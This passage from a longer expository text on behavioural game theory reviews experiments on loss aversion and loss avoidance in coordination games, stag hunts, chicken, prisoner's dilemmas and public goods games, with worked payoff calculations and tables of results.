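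A smaller λ would make the effect hard to detect. With Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's value of 1.31, the figures in the loss-aversion column would be 50, 54, 57, 53 and 50. The calculation also depends on a reference point of zero. Schneider and Leland (2015), in *Reference dependence, cooperation, and coordination in games*, specify the reference outcome differently and derive predictions about which equilibrium purely selfish players will choose. A reference point based on players' expectations can also change the predictions for the stag hunt.

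### Paying to play a coordination game

The stag hunt belongs to a larger group of coordination games, in which players have several equilibria to choose from and all prefer the same one. The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an influential experiment with such a game in 1991. Nine players each choose a whole number from 1 to 7, which the literature often calls their effort. If a player chooses e and the median choice of the group is M, that player receives, in dollars,

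0.60 + 0.10M − 0.05(M − e)².

The last term penalises a player for departing from the median, so each player does best by matching the median. There are seven equilibria, one for each number. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1, but the groups did not move to 7. They started in between, and in every treatment the median was the same in the last round as in the first.

In *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) charged participants a fee to play. The fee was large enough that participants would lose money at the inefficient equilibria they had initially chosen. The groups then coordinated on better equilibria.

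When the fee was optional, the improvement in coordination had a familiar explanation, which game theorists call forward induction. Someone who chooses to pay presumably expects to earn the fee back, so other players can infer that this person will choose a high number. But coordination also improved when the fee was compulsory, and players can't infer anyone's intentions from a fee that everyone has to pay. Cachon and Camerer concluded that participants expected others to avoid strategies that always lose money.

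Suppose the players in the 1991 game must pay a compulsory fee of $1.12. Choosing 4 earns at most $1.05, when the median is 5, and lower choices earn less, so anyone who chooses 4 or below is certain to lose money. Choosing 5 earns $1.15 if the median is 6, which covers the fee, but only $1.10 if everyone chooses 5, which does not. The only equilibria in which players make a profit are those at 6 and 7.

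Cachon and Camerer distinguished two versions of loss avoidance. In the first, players avoid strategies that have only negative payoffs, which rules out the numbers 1 to 4 in this example. In the second, players avoid strategies that have a negative payoff in equilibrium, which also rules out 5.

A personal dislike of losses cannot produce this effect by itself. If a player expects the median to be 4, all seven choices lose money after the fee, so the fixed penalty and the loss-aversion coefficient cancel, as in any game with only losses. The best choice is still 4. A player has reason to choose a higher number only if they expect others to do so, and the fee matters because it gives everyone the same reason to expect this. Colin Camerer later described loss avoidance as a principle for inferring what others will do rather than a principle of individual choice. It is therefore a way of selecting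 among equilibria, whereas the fixed penalty b is part of a person's own value function. The two can reinforce each other, since players who believe that others dislike a certain loss may act on that belief even if they do not share the dislike.

Accounts of Cachon and Camerer's results differ on whether loss avoidance also worked in their minimum-effort game, where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, so one low choice spoils the outcome for everybody. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, report that it did. Rydval and Ortmann (2005), in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, report that it failed unless forward induction helped. The disagreement is odd because Andreas Ortmann co-wrote both papers. The disagreement also matters here because a stag hunt is a minimum-effort game with two players and two levels of effort.

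Including some negative payoffs in a game has less effect than making a strategy certain to lose. In the 1991 game, players could lose money by choosing a number far from the median. Choosing 7, for instance, loses $1.10 if the median is 1. Devetag and Ortmann (2010) suspected that these losses had scared people away from high numbers. In *Classic coordination failures revisited*, they tested this by adding 1.30 to every payoff, which made all of them positive.

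Lowering the payoffs did not significantly affect first-round choices. The median choice was 6 among the 36 participants who faced possible losses and 5 among the 36 who did not, the opposite of the predicted direction. The groups with possible losses had first-round medians of 5, 6, 6 and 7, and all ended at 6. The groups without possible losses started at 5, 6, 5 and 4, and each ended where it started.

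Fear of a possible loss evidently did not hold these players back much, but with only four groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The payoffs also differed between conditions by more than a constant. To keep the largest possible earnings the same, the experimenters halved the exchange rate from points to euros when all payoffs were positive. This halved the monetary value of every difference between payoffs, including the cost of missing the median.

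### A certain loss in the stag hunt

Cachon and Camerer conjectured that loss avoidance could also restore cooperation in the stag hunt. Earlier experiments had found that many players prefer the safe but inefficient equilibrium when it is risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this, the safe equilibrium is risk dominant when the threshold belief is above 50 per cent.

Rydval and Ortmann tested the conjecture in Prague. Participants who had not studied game theory received a sheet of stag hunts and had five minutes to choose an action in each, in any order and without feedback. The experimenters then drew about 15 per cent of the pairs and paid them for one randomly chosen game, on top of an initial endowment. Defecting paid the same whatever the other player did, so T and P were equal. The payoffs below are in Czech koruna (about 30 to the dollar), and the threshold is for a player with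 linear utility.

| Game | R | T and P | S | Threshold belief | Participants who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 29% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 57% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 20 | −10 | −50 | 57% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 240 | 150 | 30 | 57% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 60 | −30 | −150 | 57% | 47.5% |

Game 1 is a control, in which cooperation is both efficient and risk dominant. Game 3 is Game 2 with 60 subtracted from every payoff. Game 4 is Game 2 with every payoff tripled, and Game 5 is Game 4 with 180 subtracted from every payoff. In Games 3 and 5, defecting always loses money and only mutual cooperation brings a gain.

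Subtracting the same amount from every payoff increased cooperation significantly, by about 10 percentage points, at the lower stakes (Games 2 and 3) and had no effect at the higher stakes (Games 4 and 5). About 70 per cent of participants made the same choice in both games of any pair. Between Games 2 and 3, 19.2 per cent switched to cooperation and 9.0 per cent switched away from it. Between Games 4 and 5, 15.8 per cent switched in each direction.

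Loss aversion predicts the opposite of the result in Game 3. With λ = 2, defecting is worth −20 and cooperating with a defector is worth −100. This raises the threshold from 57 to 67 per cent, so cooperation should have fallen. A fixed penalty lowers the threshold because it applies to every outcome except mutual cooperation. With a penalty of 12 koruna and λ = 1, the threshold in Game 3 is 40/82, or 49 per cent.

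Rydval and Ortmann explain the null result at triple stakes by supposing that the possible loss of 150 koruna made loss aversion strong enough to override loss avoidance. However, one value function with a mild slope and a modest fixed penalty can produce the results at both stakes without any increase in loss aversion. Tripling the payoffs triples the effect of the slope on every difference between losses, while the penalty stays the same size, so its relative effect shrinks. The net effect is to lower the threshold in Game 3 if b is greater than 20(λ − 1), but in Game 5 only if b is greater than 60(λ − 1). With λ = 1.31 and b = 12, the threshold falls from 57 to 54 per cent in Game 3 and rises to 59 per cent in Game 5.

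Curvature could explain the result at low stakes but not why it disappeared at high stakes. With an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 1.31, subtracting 60 lowers the threshold from about 60 per cent to 56 per cent. Tripling every payoff leaves both figures unchanged, because a power function multiplies all the values by the same factor, so cooperation should have risen as much between Games 4 and 5 as between Games 2 and 3. Participants also showed no sign of increasing risk aversion at higher stakes when all payoffs were gains, since they cooperated almost equally often in Games 2 and 4.

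Expectations about others may partly explain why more people cooperated in Game 3 (58 per cent) than in Game 2 (48 per cent). In Game 2, a cooperator could expect to earn about 44 koruna from a randomly chosen partner, compared with 50 for a defector. In Game 3, a cooperator could expect to lose about 9 koruna, while a defector was certain to lose 10. Cooperation in Game 3 was therefore just common enough to be the better choice even for someone who was not loss averse but correctly predicted that others would try to avoid a loss. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it shows how loss avoidance can sustain itself when people expect it of each other.

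It is less certain whether participants felt these losses as real. Defecting in Game 3 cost about 33 cents, and the endowment covered most possible losses. Rydval and Ortmann acknowledge that if participants had added the endowment to their payoffs, only Game 5 in one of the three sessions could have left anyone with a loss. When two of the winners lost 50 koruna in Game 3, one never came forward and the experimenters let the other decide whether to pay. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, a study of choices among lotteries, found that the vast majority of its participants combined losses with the endowment, and calls this finding devastating for applying the theory directly to its data. The difference between Games 2 and 3 suggests that some of the Prague participants still treated zero as a boundary, though perhaps only the minority who switched.

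Feltovich and colleagues made participants play three versions of the stag hunt that differed only in the level of the payoffs. They looked for two forms of loss avoidance, which differ from Cachon and Camerer's two versions:

- Certain-loss avoidance means avoiding a strategy that is sure to lose in favour of one that might bring a gain. In the stag hunt it favours cooperation if R is the only gain, as in Rydval and Ortmann's Games 3 and 5.
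- Possible-loss avoidance means avoiding a strategy that might lose in favour of one that is sure to bring a gain. It favours defection if S is the only loss.

Behaviour differed across the three versions. The differences were hard to detect in the first round but grew over time, and all the significant ones were in the direction that these two forms of loss avoidance predict.

Both loss aversion and a fixed penalty raise the threshold when S is the only loss, so evidence of possible-loss avoidance does not by itself favour a fixed penalty. The published version, *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria* (2012), defines loss avoidance as an effect of payoffs changing sign, which leaves open whether it comes from a jump or a change of slope. Certain-loss avoidance distinguishes the two explanations better, because loss aversion alone works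 against it. In the worked example, making R the only gain raises the threshold from 50 to 57 per cent under loss aversion but lowers it to 25 per cent under a fixed penalty.

A tipping point at the threshold would explain the growth over time. Suppose that 55 per cent of a group cooperate in the first round of both the original game and the version with 1 subtracted, and that losses count double. In the original game the threshold is 50 per cent, so cooperators do better and others learn to join them. In the version with a possible loss the threshold is 60 per cent, so defectors do better and cooperation declines, and the two groups can end at opposite equilibria. If so, Rydval and Ortmann's single choices without feedback may understate the effect of losses on people who play the stag hunt repeatedly. But players who dislike losing may also abandon an action because it has cost them money,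 without working out a threshold.

### A possible crash in chicken

Nick Feltovich tested how subtracting a constant from every payoff affects play in chicken, which he calls by its other common name, hawk-dove. The name comes from biology, where the game describes two animals contesting a resource. An aggressive "hawk" defeats a "dove" that gives way, but two hawks injure each other. Playing dove counts as cooperating and playing hawk as defecting.

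Feltovich (2011), in *The Effect of Subtracting a Constant from all Payoffs*, compared two games whose payoffs differed only by a constant. All payoffs were positive in one game, while in the other they were negative if both players chose hawk and positive otherwise. Participants played either with the same partner or with randomly matched partners. Under both arrangements, play differed substantially and significantly between the games, in a way consistent with loss aversion. Feltovich called this the strongest evidence he knew of that people treat gains and losses differently in games.

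In the worked example, this change corresponds to subtracting 1 from every payoff. Loss aversion with λ = 2 raises the equilibrium rate of cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent. Curvature also raises the rate, but only from 56 to 57 per cent, so it seems unlikely to explain a substantial difference.

Loss avoidance, a fixed penalty for any loss, explains the result as well as loss aversion does. When only one of the four payoffs is a loss, both theories lower the value of that outcome, so players' choices cannot distinguish them. With P = −1, for example, a fixed penalty of 1 has the same effect as λ = 2. A game in which T is the only gain would separate the two theories, because loss aversion would still favour giving way, while loss avoidance would favour defecting, the only action that could avoid a loss. Kuper-Smith and Korn later tested such games and found more consistent support for loss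 avoidance.

Feltovich's results with fixed partners are harder to derive from the equilibrium in which both players randomise. Two people who meet repeatedly can settle on an equilibrium in which one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, or they can take turns. In either case, half of their choices would be dove, whatever the value of λ. The possibility of a loss must therefore have affected players who had not settled into such a pattern, or influenced which patterns players adopted.

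The randomised equilibrium also gives a counterintuitive prediction when only one player faces a loss. Suppose the experimenter subtracts 1 from one player's payoffs and leaves the other's alone. The player who now risks a loss should still cooperate 50 per cent of the time, because that rate keeps the other player indifferent. The other player, who risks no loss, should increase their cooperation to 60 per cent. *Loss Aversion in Asymmetric Anti-Coordination Games* (Wen, Masschelein and Ratan, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind with a much more intuitive result: players who faced a possible loss chose dove, the cooperative action, more often.

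Wen and colleagues had predicted this with a level-k model, in which people reason a limited number of steps ahead, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. A player who foresees that a loss-averse opponent will give way should play hawk. However, few participants seem to have anticipated how their opponents would respond to losses. This fits poorly with the idea that losses select equilibria through shared expectations, but the situations differ. Cachon and Camerer's participants all faced the same fee and all stood to benefit from responding to it in the same way, whereas a player in hawk-dove has to foresee an opponent's fear of losses, which they may not share, and then exploit it.

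*Framing prisoners and chickens* (de Heus, Hoogervorst and van Dijk, 2010) compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, presenting the outcomes of each game as gains or as losses. Participants defected more when playing for losses than for gains in chicken, but there was no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Their attitudes to risk also predicted their choices only in chicken.

De Heus and colleagues had expected this pattern. Diminishing sensitivity makes no clear prediction in the prisoner's dilemma, because it is unclear which action is risky. In chicken, defection is clearly the risky action, since it can lead to either the best outcome or the worst. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0 and an exponent of 0.88, a player who thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect values cooperation at 2.61 and defection at 2.42. After the experimenter subtracts 6, the payoffs are 0, −2, −4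 and −6. Before multiplying by λ, the value of cooperation is now −2.61 and that of defection is −2.42, so the same player prefers to defect.

Loss aversion and a fixed penalty for losses both cancel out when every payoff is a loss, so neither can explain this result. The curvature of the value function is consistent with the direction of the effect. Ispano and Schwardmann cite the result in support of their own explanation of the traveler's dilemma, because losses led players to choose the riskier action more often in both stag hunt and chicken.

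The lack of difference in the prisoner's dilemma fits a selfish player who always picks the dominant action. It fits less well with a selfish, loss-averse player whose choices are partly random, or with Sun and colleagues' finding that people cooperate less over losses.

Mistakes could also have contributed to the result in chicken. Ispano and Schwardmann criticise de Heus and colleagues for ignoring strategic sophistication, which was lower over losses in Ispano and Schwardmann's own experiment. If most people playing for gains gave way, choosing more randomly over losses would have raised the rate of defection even if attitudes to risk stayed the same. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because risk attitudes were linked to choices in chicken. Ispano and Schwardmann add that de Heus and colleagues' version of chicken was not a social dilemma, so players who gave way were not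 necessarily cooperating to reach the best joint outcome.

The two chicken experiments are consistent, even though losses increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other. Feltovich turned only the crash into a loss, while de Heus and colleagues compared a game with only gains to one with only losses. For payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, a value function with λ = 2 and an exponent of 0.88 gives an equilibrium cooperation rate of 56 per cent. The rate rises to 67 per cent if every payoff is lowered by 1, but falls to 47 per cent if every payoff is lowered by 7. If the payoffs were lowered step by step, people would therefore give way more often while the crash was the only loss, and less often once every outcome was a loss.

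## Avoiding any loss or weighing losses more heavily: seven experiments

Feltovich's game of chicken could not distinguish loss aversion from a fixed penalty for losses, because a crash was the only loss. Kuper-Smith and Korn ran seven experiments that included games in which the two would lead to different behavior. Their participants avoided losses fairly consistently, but showed no consistent tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

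The distinction also affects how to read older evidence. According to Ert and Erev's *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (2013), people are more likely to behave as loss aversion predicts when that behaviour also maximises their chance of a positive outcome. Giving way in Feltovich's game of chicken maximised that chance because it guaranteed a gain.

### From no losses to four

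Kuper-Smith and Korn started with games that had four positive payoffs and subtracted larger and larger constants. This produced games with no losses, one, two, three or four, which they call Categories 1 to 5. For their predictions, they valued each payoff as

v(x) = x if x ≥ 0,

v(x) = λx − b if x < 0.

A loss-averse player has λ = 2 and b = 0, and a loss-avoiding player has λ = 1 and b = 4. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) explains that prospect theory's value function may in general have a jump of this kind at the reference point, but standard versions of the theory set the jump to zero.

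Subtracting 6 from each payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1 leaves 1, −1, −3 and −5, three of which are losses. If the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, defecting is worth 2 more than cooperating in raw payoffs. Under loss aversion with λ = 2, losses count double, so the values are 1, −2, −6 and −10. Cooperating is then worth (−2 − 10)/2 = −6 and defecting (1 − 6)/2 = −2.5, a difference of 3.5. Under loss avoidance, each loss carries a fixed penalty of 4, so the values are 1, −5, −7 and −9. Cooperating is then worth −7 and defecting −3, a difference of 4. Both theories predict less cooperation after the subtraction, so this game cannot distinguish between them.

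The same four payoffs do distinguish avoiding any loss from weighing losses more heavily when they form a stag hunt (R = 1, T = −1, P = −3, S = −5) or a game of chicken (T = 1, R = −1, S = −3, P = −5). In both games, cooperating and defecting have the same average raw payoff across the other player's two possible moves.

| Three-loss game | Loss aversion: cooperate | Loss aversion: defect | Loss avoidance: cooperate | Loss avoidance: defect |
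|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −6 | −2.5 | −7 | −3 |
| Stag hunt | −4.5 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| Chicken | −4 | −4.5 | −6 | −4 |

In the stag hunt, loss aversion slightly favours defection, while loss avoidance strongly favours cooperation. In chicken, both preferences are reversed.

Kuper-Smith and Korn's S-shaped choice curve converts these differences into rates of cooperation. For the payoffs here, the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−(L + 2))), where L is again the average lead of cooperation. The next table gives the predicted percentages, first for a loss-averse player and then for a loss-avoiding one.

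| Losses | The four payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 50, 50 | 88, 88 | 88, 88 |
| One | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 38, 12 | 82, 50 | 92, 98 |
| Two | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 27, 50 | 73, 88 | 95, 88 |
| Three | 1, −1, −3, −5 | 18, 12 | 82, 98 | 92, 50 |
| Four | −1, −3, −5, −7 | 12, 50 | 88, 88 | 88, 88 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, loss aversion predicts that cooperation falls steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, while loss avoidance predicts sharp dips only in the one-loss and three-loss games.

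The dips occur where defecting makes a loss less likely. Defecting lowers the chance of a loss by 50 percentage points when there are one or three losses, which is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, but doesn't change that chance when there are two.

In the stag hunt and chicken, loss avoidance raises cooperation in either the one-loss or the three-loss version and lowers it in the other, whereas loss aversion has the same effect in both versions.

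Kuper-Smith and Korn tested for loss avoidance in the prisoner's dilemma by comparing cooperation in the games with one or three losses with cooperation in all the others. Loss aversion predicts almost the same average cooperation in both groups, 28 and 30 per cent in this example, so it could hardly explain a large difference between them. Earlier stag hunt experiments, including those of Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda, used only games with zero, one or three losses, so differences in average payoff or in loss aversion may have contributed to their results.

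### Repeated games for money

The first three experiments took place in a laboratory in Hamburg, with 24, 46 and 44 participants after exclusions. Participants sat in groups of six at computers separated by partitions. Each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with every other member of the group, without knowing who the current partner was. The payoffs changed every five rounds in the first experiment and every three in the others. Participants earned €9 an hour, and their decisions could raise or lower this by up to €2 in the first experiment and €5 in the other two.

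In the first experiment, participants cooperated in 47.2 per cent of rounds with one or three losses and 50.3 per cent of the others, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). They also cooperated more with four losses than with none (54.2 per cent against 47.3), the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. Neither difference appeared in the second experiment, which the researchers had preregistered. The cooperation rate was 46.0 per cent in both groups of games, and the rates with no losses and with four were 45.9 and 45.7 per cent.

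The third experiment, also preregistered, again found significant loss avoidance (p = 0.006) but no loss aversion. It varied the stakes over four levels, the largest eight times the smallest, but this had no significant effect on cooperation or loss avoidance. In Rydval and Ortmann's stag hunts, by contrast, subtracting a constant increased cooperation only at the lower stakes. The range of stakes in Hamburg was limited, however, since no participant could win or lose more than €5 overall.

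Kuper-Smith and Korn then pooled the three experiments in an exploratory analysis that controlled for the partner's previous move. Loss avoidance had a highly significant but small effect, equivalent to cooperation falling by about four percentage points from a baseline of 50 per cent. They found no evidence of loss aversion. The partner's previous move had a far larger effect. The odds of cooperating were about twelve times as high if the partner had just cooperated, and 79 per cent of all decisions matched the partner's previous one.

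This copying probably explains why loss avoidance had so little effect. Someone whose partner always defects will usually defect too, whatever the payoffs, so the prospect of a loss has little influence on their choice.

The test for loss aversion was also weaker than it seems. Kuper-Smith and Korn derived their predictions from a single round, in which a loss-averse player has twice as strong an incentive to defect when all four payoffs are losses as when none are. But the loss-aversion parameter, λ, cancels out of the critical discount factor, δ*, when every payoff is a loss, so comparing these games could not detect loss aversion in participants who considered future rounds.

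The researchers had also expected loss avoidance to depend on social value orientation, a measure of how much people care about others' payoffs. They measured this orientation in the second and third experiments and found no correlation with loss avoidance. The result is compatible with De Dreu and McCusker's proposal, which was that motives determine how people respond to the weight of losses, not to a fixed penalty for any loss.

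### One hypothetical decision

Kuper-Smith and Korn then switched to one-shot games to remove the influence of a partner's earlier moves. The fourth experiment had 83 participants in the laboratory before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. The other three recruited people online in the United Kingdom and had 447, 603 and 603 participants after exclusions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five categories and gave no feedback. The choices were hypothetical.

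The fourth and fifth experiments used only the prisoner's dilemma. In the sixth, participants played a stag hunt first, and in the seventh they played chicken and then a stag hunt before the prisoner's dilemma. Both of these experiments were preregistered. The percentages of participants who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma were:

| Experiment | One or three losses | None, two or four losses | No losses | Four losses |
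|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.7 | 63.5 | not tested | not tested |
| 5 | 36 | 49 | 51 | 43 |
| 6 | 39 | 66 | 68 | 54 |
| 7 | 47 | 63 | 66 | 52 |

The dips were significant in all four experiments and ranged from 13 to 27 percentage points. In the sixth experiment, cooperation was only 25 per cent with three losses, which implies about 53 per cent with one loss. The fixed penalty in the worked example predicts equal dips.

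Optimism about the other player cooperating could explain why the dip was deeper with three losses. In that game, defecting avoids a loss only if the other player cooperates, so players who expect cooperation have more reason to defect, whereas in the one-loss game defecting avoids a loss only if the other player defects. Some loss aversion on top of the penalty would also make the dip deeper with three losses, because loss aversion predicts less cooperation in that game than in the one-loss game.

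The stag hunt and chicken provided the sharper test, because loss avoidance now had to raise cooperation in some games and lower it in others:

| Game | One loss | None, two or four losses | Three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, Experiment 6 | 77 | 86 | 99 |
| Stag hunt, Experiment 7 | 74 | 82 | 87 |
| Chicken, Experiment 7 | 91 | 76 | 49 |

Comparing each middle figure with the figures on either side gives six differences, all in the direction that loss avoidance predicts. The differences in the sixth experiment's stag hunt and in chicken were significant. In the seventh experiment's stag hunt, only the difference between one loss and three losses was significant (p = 0.011). Participants had played chicken just before this stag hunt, which may have affected their choices, but the experiment did not vary the order of the games.

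The same people played both games in the sixth experiment. In the three-loss category, nearly all of them cooperated in the stag hunt but only a quarter did so in the prisoner's dilemma, so at least 74 per cent must have switched from cooperating to defecting. Some switching is normal, since defection is dominant only in the prisoner's dilemma, but overall cooperation fell by just 20 points between the two games in the categories where loss avoidance has no effect.

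Participants avoided losses even at the other player's expense. When three of a player's four possible payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken are losses, the player can gain only by defecting while the other cooperates, and defecting guarantees the other player a loss. Most participants in the prisoner's dilemma and about half in chicken still defected.

### The inconsistent evidence for loss aversion

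In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was lower with four losses than with none in all three experiments that tested it. The difference was significant in the sixth and seventh experiments, where it was 14 percentage points. Sun and colleagues found a gap of the same size when each participant played one game for real money. In this comparison, at least, the results are consistent with loss aversion.

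But loss aversion also predicts that the cooperation rate in games with two losses should fall between the rates with none and with four. The reported averages imply that it was higher than both, at about 76 per cent in the sixth experiment and 71 per cent in the seventh. Whatever lowered cooperation in games with four losses, such as a change in motives or the prospect of ending up poorer, seems to have had no effect when only two outcomes were losses.

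The stag hunt results contradicted loss aversion. Loss aversion predicts the least cooperation in games with two losses, because the payoff a player gives up by cooperating with a defector counts double, while the payoff gained by cooperating with a cooperator does not. This prediction holds whatever a player believes about the other, unless they are certain what the other will do. In the sixth experiment, however, the cooperation rate was 92 per cent with two losses and 82 per cent with none or four. In the seventh, the rates were 90 and 78 per cent. Both differences were significant. In chicken, the rates were 80 and 74 per cent, a difference in the direction loss aversion predicts, but not a significant one.

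A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) below 1 could explain the stag hunt results, but it would raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with four losses, where the same participants cooperated less. Because no single λ fits both games, the mixed results are hard to attribute to differences between people, although the many loss-tolerant people that Chapman and colleagues found could weaken a group average.

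A concern for other people's losses might explain the high cooperation with two losses. In all three games, cooperating then guarantees the other player a gain, and defecting guarantees them a loss. The choice doesn't affect the player's own chance of a loss, so someone who cares even a little about the other person's losses has an extra reason to cooperate. With one loss or three in the prisoner's dilemma, that concern conflicts with the player's own wish to avoid a loss. This explanation would fit participants' willingness to impose losses to protect themselves, but the experiments did not test it.

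Expectations are another possible explanation. After playing, participants in the online experiments rated how likely the other person was to cooperate. When the researchers included these ratings in their analysis of the sixth experiment's stag hunt, the reversed effect of loss aversion was no longer significant. They had preregistered including the ratings but later decided it was a mistake, because the payoffs may have influenced both the choice and the rating, and people may adjust what they say they expected to fit what they have done.

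### Could strong curvature produce the same pattern?

The main rival explanation for the dips is diminishing sensitivity. Even without a penalty or loss aversion, an S-shaped value function is steepest near zero, so a payoff just above zero differs greatly in value from one just below it. In the worked example, an exponent of 0.88 lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 50 to 44 per cent, whether the game has one loss or three, and an exponent of 0.7 lowers it to 38 per cent. Curvature also predicts the observed order in the stag hunt and chicken.

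Kuper-Smith and Korn consider this unlikely because typical estimates of the exponents are close to 1 (0.88 for gains and 0.92 for losses). Curvature alone also predicts slightly less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with two losses than with none or four, whereas the reported averages imply more. But the sizes of the dips are not decisive, because they depend on how noisily people choose, which the simulation assumed rather than estimated.

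Experiments with lotteries give more direct evidence against curvature. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, offered 141 students a choice between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes in euros:

- one loss: −45, 0.50, 1 and 52;
- three losses: −40, −1, −0.50 and 56.

The lottery with three losses has a higher average payoff and lower variance, and it is the better choice under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters. Yet 68.8 per cent chose the lottery with one loss. A strongly curved value function, with an exponent below about 0.65, could explain this preference, so Zeisberger lowered the middle outcomes until both lotteries had three losses. Strong curvature would still favour the lottery that originally had one loss, but only 41.8 per cent now chose it. In a third version, both lotteries had one loss and choices split almost evenly. Zeisberger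 counts this as further evidence against curvature, but the even split is less informative because, according to the published calculations, strong curvature would now favour the lottery that originally had three losses.

Zeisberger concludes that the value function has a jump at the reference point rather than a kink, and suggests a model that subtracts an amount proportional to the total probability of losing. With a linear value function, this is the same as Kuper-Smith and Korn's fixed penalty. However, Zeisberger also cites a 2015 study that asked people to price lotteries and found no aversion to the probability of losing.

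### Hypothetical choices and assumed beliefs

The largest effects came from hypothetical choices. Kuper-Smith and Korn argue that people who avoid imaginary losses will probably also avoid real ones. Students in Berger's study cooperated less when playing for real money than in a hypothetical game. That is a reason to distrust the overall rates of cooperation in hypothetical games, but not necessarily the differences between categories.

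The paid experiments also involved repeated play, so they cannot separate the effect of payment from that of repetition. In Zeisberger's lotteries, one participant in 20 played for real money, and 47 people made the same kind of choice 50 times. They chose the lottery with fewer losses 74 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 73 per cent in the last ten. People can therefore keep avoiding losses despite repetition and the chance of real payment. This makes it more likely that loss avoidance was weak in the Hamburg games because the partners influenced each other.

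The online experiments excluded anyone who made a mistake in the test questions. This removed half of the 902 participants in the fifth experiment and one in five in each of the next two. There is no sign that losses caused more mistakes in the sixth experiment, as they seem to have done in Toulouse. If they had, the categories would have lost different numbers of people, but 129 participants remained in the one-loss category, 117 in the two-loss category and 126 in the three-loss category.

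Kuper-Smith and Korn assume in their simulations that players see a 50 per cent chance of cooperation. They report that using participants' own estimates did not change the predictions, and the form of the fixed penalty may explain why. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty adds (1 − p)b to the advantage of defecting with one loss and pb with three, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. These amounts always sum to b. An optimist should therefore show a smaller dip in cooperation with one loss and a larger dip with three, but roughly the same dip on average. The assumption matters more for predictions about a single category. For example, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has no reason to fear the only loss in the one-loss game.

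### Measuring the penalty

None of the seven experiments estimated b, λ or the curvature for individual participants. One choice per game gave too little information about each person, and Kuper-Smith and Korn designed the payoffs to detect loss avoidance rather than measure it. It is therefore unclear whether most people apply a modest penalty to losses or a minority applies a large one.

No direct replication seems to have appeared yet, but *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimated a fixed penalty for each person in a related experiment. In two tasks, 49 students in China chose whether to keep a small sum or risk half of it for a chance to double it. The outcome depended on luck in one task and on whether a partner supposedly cooperated in the other. The students took fewer risks with partners than with lotteries at the same odds. The study's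 model included both loss aversion and a fixed penalty for betrayal, and the penalty predicted choices more strongly than loss aversion did.

Reviewers of *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* doubted that the data could support this comparison. The fixed cost appeared to be zero for about half of the participants, and models with and without it fitted almost equally well. The fixed cost may also have reflected a dislike of unequal outcomes, because the partner took the money that the participant lost. In response, the researchers promised to simplify the model, refit it and interpret the fixed cost more cautiously.

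Even if players dislike betrayal itself, that alone could not produce the dips in cooperation that Kuper-Smith and Korn found. A player who cooperates with a defector is betrayed in all five categories, whether the payoff is a gain or a loss, so the dislike would lower cooperation in all of them.

In *Losses and gains in social dilemmas*, the doctoral thesis that first presented the seven experiments, Kuper-Smith (2023) proposes a further change to the value function, with separate jumps for gains and losses and zero treated as neither. Testing this idea requires games with payoffs of exactly zero. Without them, every outcome is either a gain or a loss, so a bonus of 1 for any gain and a penalty of 3 for any loss would lead to the same choices as a penalty of 4 for any loss alone.

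The thesis also describes a way to change the signs of the numbers players see without changing the game. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, while defecting does nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The same game results if cooperating gives each player 1, while defecting gives the player 2 and takes 2 from the other. Cooperating looks like a loss in the first description and a gain in the second. An experiment with both descriptions could show whether people avoid ending up with a loss or only avoid actions that appear to cost them something.

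## Public goods that bring a gain or prevent a loss

A public good is something everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air or a lighthouse. A group may have to pay to create one or to keep one it already has. If losses weigh more than gains, people should value a public good more when they stand to lose it. Whether they also contribute more depends on the rules of the game, especially how many contributors the group needs.

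### Linear and threshold games

In a linear public goods game, each player divides some tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the group account is worth m to every member of the group, where m is less than 1 but large enough for the group as a whole to gain. With five players and m = 0.5, a contributed token earns the group 2.5 in total, of which the contributor gets 0.5. If each player has 60 tokens, everyone earns 150 when all of them contribute everything and 60 when nobody contributes.

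A player always earns 0.5 more by keeping a token than by contributing it, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, so loss aversion around a fixed reference point cannot change which strategy is dominant.

In a threshold game, each player chooses whether to pay a fixed cost, and the group receives the public good only if at least k players pay. If exactly k − 1 others pay, a player's payment secures the good and is worth making if the good is worth more than the cost. If more of the others pay, the player gets the good without paying, and if fewer do, the payment is wasted. Neither action is dominant, so the value function can change even a consistent player's choice.

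### One contributor or all of them

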